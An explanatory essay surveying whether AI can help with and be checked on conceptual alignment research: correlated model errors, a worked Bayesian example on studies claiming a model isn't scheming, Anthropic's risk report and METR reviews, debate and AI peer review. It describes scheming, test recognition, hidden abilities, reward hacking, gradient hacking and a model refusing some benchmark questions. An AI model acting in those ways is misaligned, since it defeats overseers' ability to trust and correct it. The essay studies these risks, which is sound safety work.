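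A tester who knows that a file is missing can tell that a report is incomplete. But no one has a full list of the objections to a new alignment concept, so a reader would not be able to tell whether an assessment of it had left some out.

### Is the gap closing?

Models are getting better at judging conceptual arguments. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect that, if the trend continues, LMCA scores will start levelling off near their ceiling around August 2027. In 2025, the models that ranked arguments best generally also did best on other tests, which suggests that conceptual judgement improves along with general ability.

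However, the models that do best on other benchmarks don't always do best on the CRI. Fable 5 led Anthropic's models on many other benchmarks in August 2026, but Opus 5 scored higher on the CRI. Fable 5 refused some of the questions, and Opus 5 answered those in its place. Google's and Meta's best models on many other tests weren't their best on the CRI either. So a laboratory that wants help with alignment concepts can't assume that its most capable model is the best judge.

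Progress on checkable work has been speeding up. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, but the estimate is still quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable changes to the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine most of the reasoning.

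Although one line is straight and the other is getting steeper, their scales are too different for us to conclude that the gap is widening. METR used a version of an index that merges many benchmarks and has no fixed maximum, whereas an LMCA score can't rise much above 85. Equal steps on one don't correspond to equal steps on the other. Nobody has yet measured both kinds of work in a common unit, such as the share of cases in which experts would prefer the model's answer to a colleague's.

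Most AI benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. Even these benchmarks are becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. There is one main index of conceptual judgement, and its most relevant part depends largely on one person's ratings.

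The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed in interviews, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last. This is better evidence that AI can produce ideas than that it can judge untestable ones, because a company can test an idea about training by training a model.

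LMCA will become harder to interpret as models approach its ceiling. A weak model that disagrees with an expert is usually wrong, but once a model judges arguments about as well as the experts do, either side could be mistaken, and the score still counts the disagreement against the model. In 2025 Cooper rechecked most of the ratings in the validation set with the best AI judges' opinions available, and the group felt that these opinions added little beyond the benefit of a second check. If experts start changing their minds after reading a newer model's objections, and can still defend the change some months later without the model's help, that would be a stronger sign of good judgement than a few more points on the index.

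## Would many AI-written studies share the same mistake?

An alignment team would be unwise to declare a powerful model safe because of one argument, so it would collect many studies and become more confident if they agreed. That added confidence is reasonable only if the studies wouldn't all make the same mistake. Human researchers share mistakes too, but the danger could be greater when copies of one model write most of the studies.

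### Two ways a mistake can hide

An argument can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose a study reasons that a scheming model would write down its plans, that this model's written reasoning contains no such plans, and that the model is therefore not scheming. The conclusion follows from the premises, so neither a reader nor a consistency test like ACCoRD will find a contradiction. But the premise about written plans can be false, as Baker and colleagues' reward-hacking experiment showed. Finding such a mistake requires evidence from outside the argument, such as a study of what the model actually does.

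Many studies can also be wrong in the same way. If ten agents all judge a model by its written reasoning, their results will probably agree, so neither comparing them nor taking a majority vote will expose the mistake. Someone who reads just one study carefully might still question whether the model can be judged that way.

Mistakes are hardest to catch when they are internally consistent and shared by many studies. A careful reader would catch a slip in algebra even if ten models all made it, and an odd but internally consistent study might stand out because it contradicts nine others.

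### How sound studies add up to an overconfident assessment

Bowkis and colleagues argue that an overall safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Every study's conclusion is open to some doubt. Even if each study states that doubt correctly, the doubts are related across studies, because agents may share weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), training data and the biases of a common reward model. Reviewers also share human biases, and a whole field shares methods and concepts. Human-written research has some of these problems too, but people are not copies of each other the way agents running the same model are.

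Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten might rely on the persona selection model, a theory that explains a model's behaviour by the character that training has brought out. If the theory is wrong, that error undermines the evidence in all ten. They give no figures, but invented ones show how large the effect can be.

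Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming before anyone has studied it. In each study, a safe model always gets a reassuring result and a scheming model gets one half the time, so a reassuring result favours safety by two to one. Bayes' rule then says:

odds of scheming afterwards = odds beforehand × P(results if scheming) ÷ P(results if safe)

A 20% chance means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. If the ten studies are independent, a scheming model passes all of them with probability (½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. The odds fall to 0.25 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.00024, which is a chance of about 0.02%.

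Now suppose all ten studies rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, the results are reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. If it is true, the studies work as before:

P(ten reassuring results if scheming) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.2008

The odds of scheming are then 0.25 × 0.2008 ≈ 0.0502, so the probability is 0.0502 ÷ 1.0502 ≈ 4.8%, nearly 200 times the figure for independent studies. Out of 10,000 such models, 2,000 would be scheming. About two of those would pass ten independent studies, but about 402 would pass ten studies that shared the assumption.

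| Number of reassuring studies | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 4.8% |

After ten studies, another 990 make almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about the assumption. Testing the assumption would help much more. If a test reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 10%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 2.5%.

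This can happen even if no study overstates its own evidence. Even if each study's two-to-one figure already allows for the doubtful assumption, the answer is still 4.8%. The mistake is to multiply the ten figures as if the doubts about them were unrelated.

The example may even be too optimistic, because it gives the assumption the same chance of being false whether or not the model is scheming. Suppose the assumption is that the model can't recognise a test. A scheming model has more reason than a safe one to look for signs of a test. If the assumption is false for half of scheming models, the final chance that the model is scheming is 11%.

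### How often do models make the same mistake?

Researchers have measured shared mistakes mainly on multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on many right answers anyway. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

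Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. On the smaller leaderboard, two models of a given accuracy agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often if the same company had made them. Accuracy mattered more: Kim and colleagues' statistical model predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, but about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. The larger leaderboard is more encouraging. Sharing both a company and an underlying design added about 14 points to agreement there, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added only 5.

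Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both know the right answer will appear to share a mistake, and such cases will make up more of the apparent shared mistakes as real ones become rarer. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, and people may fall for the same ones. Kim and colleagues didn't test people, so their figures can't show that AI errors are more alike than human errors. But they cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that different models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than different people's did.

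Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and make unrelated mistakes, they will agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 85%, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, and not just its top choice.)

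Shared mistakes also make AI reviewers less useful. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B to be right 67% of the time, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%). This can happen because, as Kim and colleagues describe, a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging marks the mistake as correct.

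Both papers used models that are now old, and a multiple-choice question is very different from a research argument. We therefore can't infer from the figures how often current models would share a mistake in alignment research. But the agents in Anthropic's alignment studies tended to converge on the same methods, and studies that use the same method will often share its faults.

### Do errors become more random on harder problems?

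Random mistakes are easier to deal with than shared ones, because repeated attempts go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found some evidence that AI's mistakes become more random on harder problems. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same between attempts, such as a tendency to choose one particular wrong option, and variance is the part that changes. The tests included science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hägele and colleagues also found more random errors in longer attempts when they compared attempts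 at the same question, so the pattern can't be explained entirely by difficult questions taking longer.

On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed the same or grew with model size, but this trend was noisy.

Averaging several answers reduces variance but leaves bias alone. With *E* answers:

error = bias² + variance ÷ *E*

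Suppose bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, so one answer has an error of 0.4. Averaging ten answers reduces the error to 0.13, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.103. Averaging reduces only the variance, so the error can't go below 0.1, just as extra studies couldn't reduce the chance of scheming below 4.8%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini by averaging up to 32 answers.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI always fails on hard problems by repeating one mistake. It also suggests an easy precaution, having agents repeat an important study from the beginning. If the attempts disagree, at least some are wrong, though attempts that agree may still share a bias.

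However, each experiment reran a single model, so the results can't show whether different models have the same bias. The experiments also needed tasks with a known target. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives were appropriate for their tasks, but worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. Conceptual alignment research may well be such a case, since training would reward what reviewers approve of. Conceptual work is also hard to average, because thirty definitions of honesty have no mean in the way that thirty probabilities do.

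### What supported Anthropic's "low" risk rating?

Anthropic already publishes something close to an overall safety assessment. In August 2026 it released a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

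Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests this rating on eight claims. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four lines of evidence support this claim:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
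- It is somewhat unlikely that the particular training these models had produced it.
- The alignment assessment of the models suggests that it is unlikely.

Combining "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" into "very unlikely" can be reasonable, but how reasonable depends on whether the four lines of evidence could fail together. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they behave better when they recognise a test, that could weaken the evidence from both the alignment assessment and the experience with earlier models.

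The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may have caught mistakes that people missed, but the assessment was of Claude models. The evidence on AI judges suggests giving Claude's agreement less weight than an unrelated reviewer's.

METR reviewed the misalignment section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If a method would give a low estimate even when the risk was higher, its result is like that of a study with a false assumption, and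 adding more such results wouldn't help.

Jurkovic and colleagues' review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone who read only the public version would probably have been too confident in that monitoring.

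Limited capability is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on knowing a model's goals. A model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, even if it is misaligned. But this evidence isn't completely independent of the rest. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and a model that recognises tests could both behave well in them and hide what it can do.

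This support also gets weaker as models improve. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the risk was low, partly because of Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities. The two favourable reviews together therefore provide less evidence about alignment than they might seem to.

Benchmarks have a similar problem. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. If it has, a model could do well on ten benchmarks for the same bad reason.

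Even with greater access, the evidence is hard to combine. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its related assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Research speed is easier to measure than scheming, so combining evidence about scheming will probably be harder.

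### Mapping what the evidence depends on

Engineers face a similar problem when they write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Bowkis and colleagues cite a proposal by Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) to use a Bayesian network to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. A Bayesian network is a diagram of boxes joined by arrows, in which each box's probabilities depend on the boxes pointing to it.

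For the ten studies, the network would have one box for whether the model is scheming, one for whether the assumption is true, and one for each study. Arrows would run from the first two boxes to every study. The network would give the right answer, 4.8%, and the drawing would clearly show that all ten studies depend on the same assumption.

Such a map can also show the value of using different methods. Suppose five of the studies rest on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption has an independent 20% chance of being false. A scheming model passes each group with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/32 = 0.225, so it passes both with probability 0.225² ≈ 0.051. The chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1.2%, roughly a quarter of what it was, with the same number of studies.

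The main difficulty is that people can only map the assumptions they notice. A 19th-century physicist might have left out the assumption that light needs a medium, because hardly anyone doubted it. AI models can also be alike for reasons that outsiders don't know. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between a Google model and a model from the company Writer, but found that the two agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

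Assessors can partly allow for this by adding a box for a shared flaw that nobody has thought of. If they assume a 2% chance that such a flaw makes all ten studies reassuring, the chance of scheming comes out at about 0.5%, even if the studies are otherwise independent. The 2% would be a guess, but leaving out the box is the same as assuming there is no chance of such a flaw.

Checking studies in pairs won't find every dependency either. When two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result, and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can be related in this way, and that the relationships can change suddenly. For example, a new model might learn gradient hacking, which means deliberately influencing its own training, and every paper that had treated this as impossible would then fail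 at once.

A realistic network would also be large. Without simplifications, a conclusion that depends on ten yes-or-no assumptions needs 1,024 probabilities, most of them matters of judgement. If agents have written thousands of papers, people will probably want agents to build the network too. Those agents may overlook the same assumptions as the agents that wrote the papers.

Using different models should help with faults that come from one model's weights or training. It helps less when all the models learned the same mistaken belief from the literature, or when the people who wrote the question built a bad assumption into it. Models from different companies can make very similar mistakes, so it would be better to choose reviewers by how little their mistakes overlap than by which company built them. But measuring the overlap requires questions with known answers, and two models that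 make different mistakes on such questions in chemistry may still make the same mistake about scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues also consider relying on fewer studies, which would leave fewer relationships to work out. An agent could select the most important papers, but then people would have to trust its selection. Another option, which they call "compactification", is for an agent to produce a few new studies designed to capture the whole collection's findings. A second agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and more accurate predictions would indicate a better compactification.

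People would have much less to read, and might notice a shared assumption they would have missed among thousands of papers. But the score measures how well the new studies reproduce the old conclusions, so if the old papers all made the same mistake, the new studies would have to repeat it to score well.

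## Can people check such research with AI help?

A few condensed studies would be easier to read than thousands of papers, but someone would still have to find the mistakes in them. Human reviewers may lack the time and, on some questions, the ability. "Scalable oversight" methods help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided, usually by giving them help from AI. The best known are decomposition, critique and debate.

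### How the methods work

Decomposition breaks a hard question into easier ones. To decide whether a new honesty test works, a team might ask separately what the test measures, whether the researchers ran it properly and whether their conclusion follows. People or AI systems answer the parts, break up any that are still too hard, and combine the answers. However, some faults are visible only in the whole argument. Carlsmith expects that it will often be hard to evaluate a paper by evaluating its paragraphs. He cites a 2020 experiment by the research organisation Ought, in which breaking up programming tasks was less efficient than having one person do the whole job.

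In critique, an AI looks for faults and a person decides whether they are real. This helps when a fault is harder to find than to confirm. A reviewer might never think of the input that makes a program crash, but can run the program on that input in seconds. The person's check is needed because AI critics also invent faults.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI. Training rewards the winner, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best way to win, and the judge only has to decide the point on which the debaters still disagree at the end.

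### Taking one claim through a debate

Suppose an AI has invented a test for scheming, and a company wants to know whether to rely on it. The evidence comes from "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. Bowkis and colleagues give the relevance of such an experiment as an example of what somebody would have to judge. An invented debate about it might go like this:

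1. The first debater claims that the test would expose the next model if it were scheming. There are two premises: the test caught 19 of 20 model organisms that had a hidden goal, and a model that had learned to scheme by itself would give itself away in the same manner.
2. The second debater accepts the first premise and objects to the second. Researchers taught the organisms to hide a goal in a few hours, whereas a real schemer would have hidden its goal through months of training.
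3. The first debater answers that this makes no difference. The test looks for contradictions between a model's answers in separate conversations, and any model with something to hide will contradict itself sooner or later. The second replies that months of practice would make contradictions much rarer. They now agree about everything except that.
4. The human judge decides that practice would make contradictions much rarer. The second premise fails, so the company shouldn't rely on the test.

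The judge didn't have to rerun 20 experiments or read any code. But the verdict is still an opinion, and another expert might have decided the other way. No experiment can settle the matter until researchers have a model that they know learned to scheme by itself.

Bowkis and colleagues make the same objection to scalable oversight in general. Existing methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each small question, but experts will still disagree on some of the small questions in alignment. Breaking up the problem is still worth doing if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research. Irving co-wrote the paper, so the objection doesn't come from people hostile to debate.

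They also object that existing methods have no good way to put uncertain answers back together. Debate treats a claim as a deductive argument, in which one false step is enough to defeat the claim. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities. Suppose a claim needs five premises, and the judge correctly gives each an 80% chance of being true:

- If the premises are independent, all five are true with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.
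- If they are all true or all false together, the probability is 80%.
- If exactly one of them is always false, it is 0%.

A judge could answer every small question correctly and still have little idea whether to believe the claim. Somebody also has to judge how the premises depend on one another.

### Do debates help people find the truth?

By 2024, experiments had shown that debate could help judges when the debaters had read a text the judges couldn't see. Debate helped little or not at all when everyone had the same information.

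Newer experiments have used people who know little about the subject. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and asked them about ten unfamiliar developments in science and technology. In the basic version, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not change significantly when a single AI adviser argued for one statement (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

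This result is encouraging but modest, since guessing would get 50%. The debate group happened to start below 50%, which left it more room to improve. The adviser also had to defend whichever statement the researchers assigned, right or wrong, so an adviser free to choose might have been more useful.

When Carro and colleagues took the majority vote of small groups, accuracy rose from 43% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise it further. Confident verdicts were also more reliable. Verdicts given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of verdicts were that confident.

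The way a case is presented can sway human judges, though. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. Changing how one side presented its case, but not the evidence in the story, moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the right person.

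Liu and colleagues kept only the altered debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a random change of style would probably have less effect. But training would select for similar changes, because it rewards whatever wins.

### When the judge is an AI

People can't judge millions of debates during training, so developers would mostly use AI judges. Carro and colleagues found mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but that could be due to chance.

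Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed and criticised answers, and the weaker one judged them. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers.

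In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

This suggests that before relying on a critic, people should measure whether it is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies what it says. The first measurement requires questions with known answers, so a team reviewing a new alignment concept could only test the critic on other work and hope that its advantage carried over. Elasky and colleagues say they haven't tested fuzzier subjects.

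The best format may also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, but two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. Stronger judges may learn from watching two advisers attack each other's arguments, which weaker judges may be unable to follow.

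### Could untrained people judge new string theory?

Carlsmith doubts that these methods would go far enough on very hard questions. His example is a giant team of workers from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, trying to evaluate new research in string theory. Breaking the research into small tasks and letting the workers hear AI systems debate it probably wouldn't be enough. Professional string theorists might be in the same position if they had to evaluate string theory far beyond human ability.

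Carro and colleagues' results don't remove this doubt. One of their topics was supersonic aircraft, and a person needs no training to understand the claim that airlines once flew them. In a debate about string theory, an untrained judge might not understand what the debaters disagreed about.

Carlsmith replies that an alignment MVP only has to match the best human experts, so the people checking it could be experts judging work at their own level, which is much easier. This is a good reply for string theory, where experts exist, but nobody is yet an expert in an idea with no precedent. An alignment researcher would at least know the worry that a new concept was meant to capture, and so would be much better placed to judge it than the Mechanical Turk workers.

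Proponents of debate reply instead that the judge can be weaker than the debaters if the rules reward honesty. Part of the support for this is mathematical. Theorists have designed forms of debate in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. A 2025 version is meant to handle persuasive arguments that are too tangled for the judge to evaluate. However, theorists have also shown that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and people may well make such errors on the hardest alignment questions.

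The best experimental support comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on maths problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Neither model had access to the correct answers. When the model only wrote solutions, it learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. In a second version, the same model also played a critic that earned rewards for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept its best accuracy.

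The best accuracy with debate was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two results.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that training on a weaker judge's approval must teach a model to hide its errors. But Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, because in early runs without a limit the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time. They think the critic will probably fool the judge by default. The judge could also solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, unlike a Mechanical Turk worker reading string theory.

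Carlsmith proposes a more direct test. Developers would keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reach the same results. Success would show that AI can help people judge work outside their expertise. The participants would still be trained physicists, though, and string theory has a lot of mathematics to check.

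### AI reviewers find many real mistakes

Most alignment research will come as papers, and there is better evidence about how well AI reviews those. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of them (83%).

To find out how many mistakes a reviewer misses, researchers plant some themselves. *To Err Is Human* used 90 planted mistakes. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used 100 in ten psychology papers, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used 357 in papers on astrophysics and machine learning.

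| Papers | Planted mistakes | Found by the best single reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Published AI papers | 90 | 60% (only one reviewer tested) |
| Psychology | 100 | 71% |
| Astrophysics | 177 | 71% |
| Machine learning | 180 | 81% |

These are good results for such cheap reviewers. GPT-5.5, the best in Litvak's study, cost 30 cents a paper. Combining all the systems in that study raised the total from 71 to 93. False alarms were fairly rare in Zubeldia and colleagues' study, under 10% for most systems. Litvak didn't measure them, and combining many reviewers would probably produce more of them.

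AI reviewers seem to do worse on subjects they have learned less about. In astrophysics, most caught at most 27% of the mistakes about what other papers had found. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which had to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 47%. In machine learning, several ordinary AI reviewers caught nearly 60% without having to look anything up, apparently because they had already learned the literature. A new alignment concept would have no literature of its own for reviewers to recall or look up.

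Planted mistakes are also unlike the faults that matter most in conceptual work. Zubeldia and colleagues chose errors that were objective and easy to locate, and left out questions of novelty and importance. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) covers the harder case, where there is no list of known errors to check against. In that study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the papers' original reviewers and some from AI.

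The scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and backed by enough evidence, compared with 48% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms covered issues that no human reviewer raised. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated people did, often because they lacked knowledge of a narrow subfield's conventions. Criticisms from different AI reviewers also overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person does.

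This is good evidence that experts find AI criticism useful even when nobody knows all of a paper's faults. It can't show how many faults no reviewer found, because the scientists only rated criticisms that somebody had made.

### Why "nothing is missing" is so hard to check

People can usually check an AI's claim that a paper lacks a particular concept, but not a claim that nothing is missing. A critic can show that an argument is flawed by pointing out one flaw, but showing that it has none would require ruling out every possible flaw, including kinds nobody has thought of.

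A clean review is still worth something, but how much depends on how often the reviewer finds flaws that exist. Suppose 30% of proposals have a fatal flaw, and the reviewer finds it with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. Then:

P(flaw, given that the reviewer found none) = 0.3(1 − *d*) ÷ (0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.7)

Suppose a paper has a 30% chance of containing a fatal flaw, and *d* is the chance that a review would catch it. If *d* is 0.71, as in the best psychology result, a review that finds no fatal flaw lowers the 30% to 11%. If *d* is 0.1, it lowers it only to 28%. Researchers can estimate *d* for familiar kinds of paper by planting mistakes in them, but for a new kind of idea they don't know which mistakes to plant.

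AI is also particularly bad at noticing omissions. All seven mistakes that every system missed in Litvak's study were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the possibility that they hadn't. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found this weakness even when models could compare the shortened text with the original. On changes to computer code, three models scored at least 86 out of 100 at spotting inserted lines, but none of 14 models scored above 40 at spotting missing ones. Those models are now old, but a study from August 2026 found a similar pattern.

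In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on notes of medical consultations. They added, altered or removed one fact in each note and gave the judge a transcript of the consultation. The judges scored the flawed note below the intact one 79% to 94% of the time when the fact was extra or wrong, but only 50% to 63% when it was missing, and guessing would get 50%. In a separate study that they cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so overlooking omissions may be a weakness of AI in particular.

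Fox and colleagues found a partial remedy, in which the judge lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note, instead of answering the vague question of whether anything is missing. The better of two versions of this method flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete ones.

Reviewers in an established field can use a checklist, asking whether an experiment had a control group or enough participants. For an idea with no precedent, no such checklist exists. Before anyone had described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, a reviewer of a plan for honest AI might never have asked whether the model would report what it knew or what a person would conclude. That question was itself a new idea, so noticing that it was missing would have taken as much originality as thinking of it.

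One hope is that developers could train a model to raise objections so thoroughly that it would mention everything relevant it knew. A lower standard would be that it misses important objections no more often than human researchers do, which seems fair because people can't certify that nothing is missing either. Debate should help a little, since a critic's failure to find a flaw is more informative when the critic has a strong reason to find one. But the debaters are usually copies of one model, so if one misses a flaw, the other probably will too.

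### Compressing the research

Compactification, the proposal to replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies, would provide a kind of checklist. One new experiment might establish what forty earlier papers had each shown in part, so the new studies wouldn't be summaries.

The score depends on how well another agent can predict the old conclusions from the new studies. Suppose there are 1,000 old papers and five new studies. If the agent predicts 850 of the 1,000 conclusions correctly after reading the studies, but would have got 600 right without them, the studies added 250 correct predictions. (Bowkis and colleagues don't mention subtracting the 600, but without that step the studies would get credit for what the agent could already guess.) Developers could use this score to train agents to write more informative studies.

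The score automatically penalises some omissions. If the five studies leave out a result that many papers depend on, the predictions about those papers get worse. The original collection serves the same purpose as the transcript of a medical consultation. But an objection that appears in none of the 1,000 papers can't affect the score.

A new idea could also easily be left out. If only one paper contains it, omitting it lowers the score by at most one correct prediction in 1,000, so an agent training on this score would have little reason to include it in any of the five studies. Developers could give important papers more weight, but someone would first have to recognise which papers were important.

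## Can success on questions with known answers justify trust on open ones?

Reviewers who can't tell whether a piece of research is sound can still consider how reliable the researcher has been. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation and expects it to matter more as people become less able to judge AI's work directly.

### Judging the researcher

People often judge the work and its source together. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a long alibi partly because it is consistent and partly because few suspects could invent so much detail without contradicting themselves. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs a programmer hid on purpose, so the manager also needs some reason to think the programmer isn't hiding any.

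Carlsmith says that people who use an AI as a researcher need to know how its behaviour generalises from work they can grade to work they can't. Suppose they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that its skill will also carry over to level 3. Tools for reading a model's internal activity could add to this evidence, even if they could only rule out some kinds of deception.

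A record of this kind leaves a particular doubt. Suppose a model gets 95% of the gradable problems right and there is a 50% chance that its skill carries over to the others. If the skill doesn't carry over, the model gets 30% of those right. Its expected accuracy on the problems nobody can grade is:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30% = 62.5%

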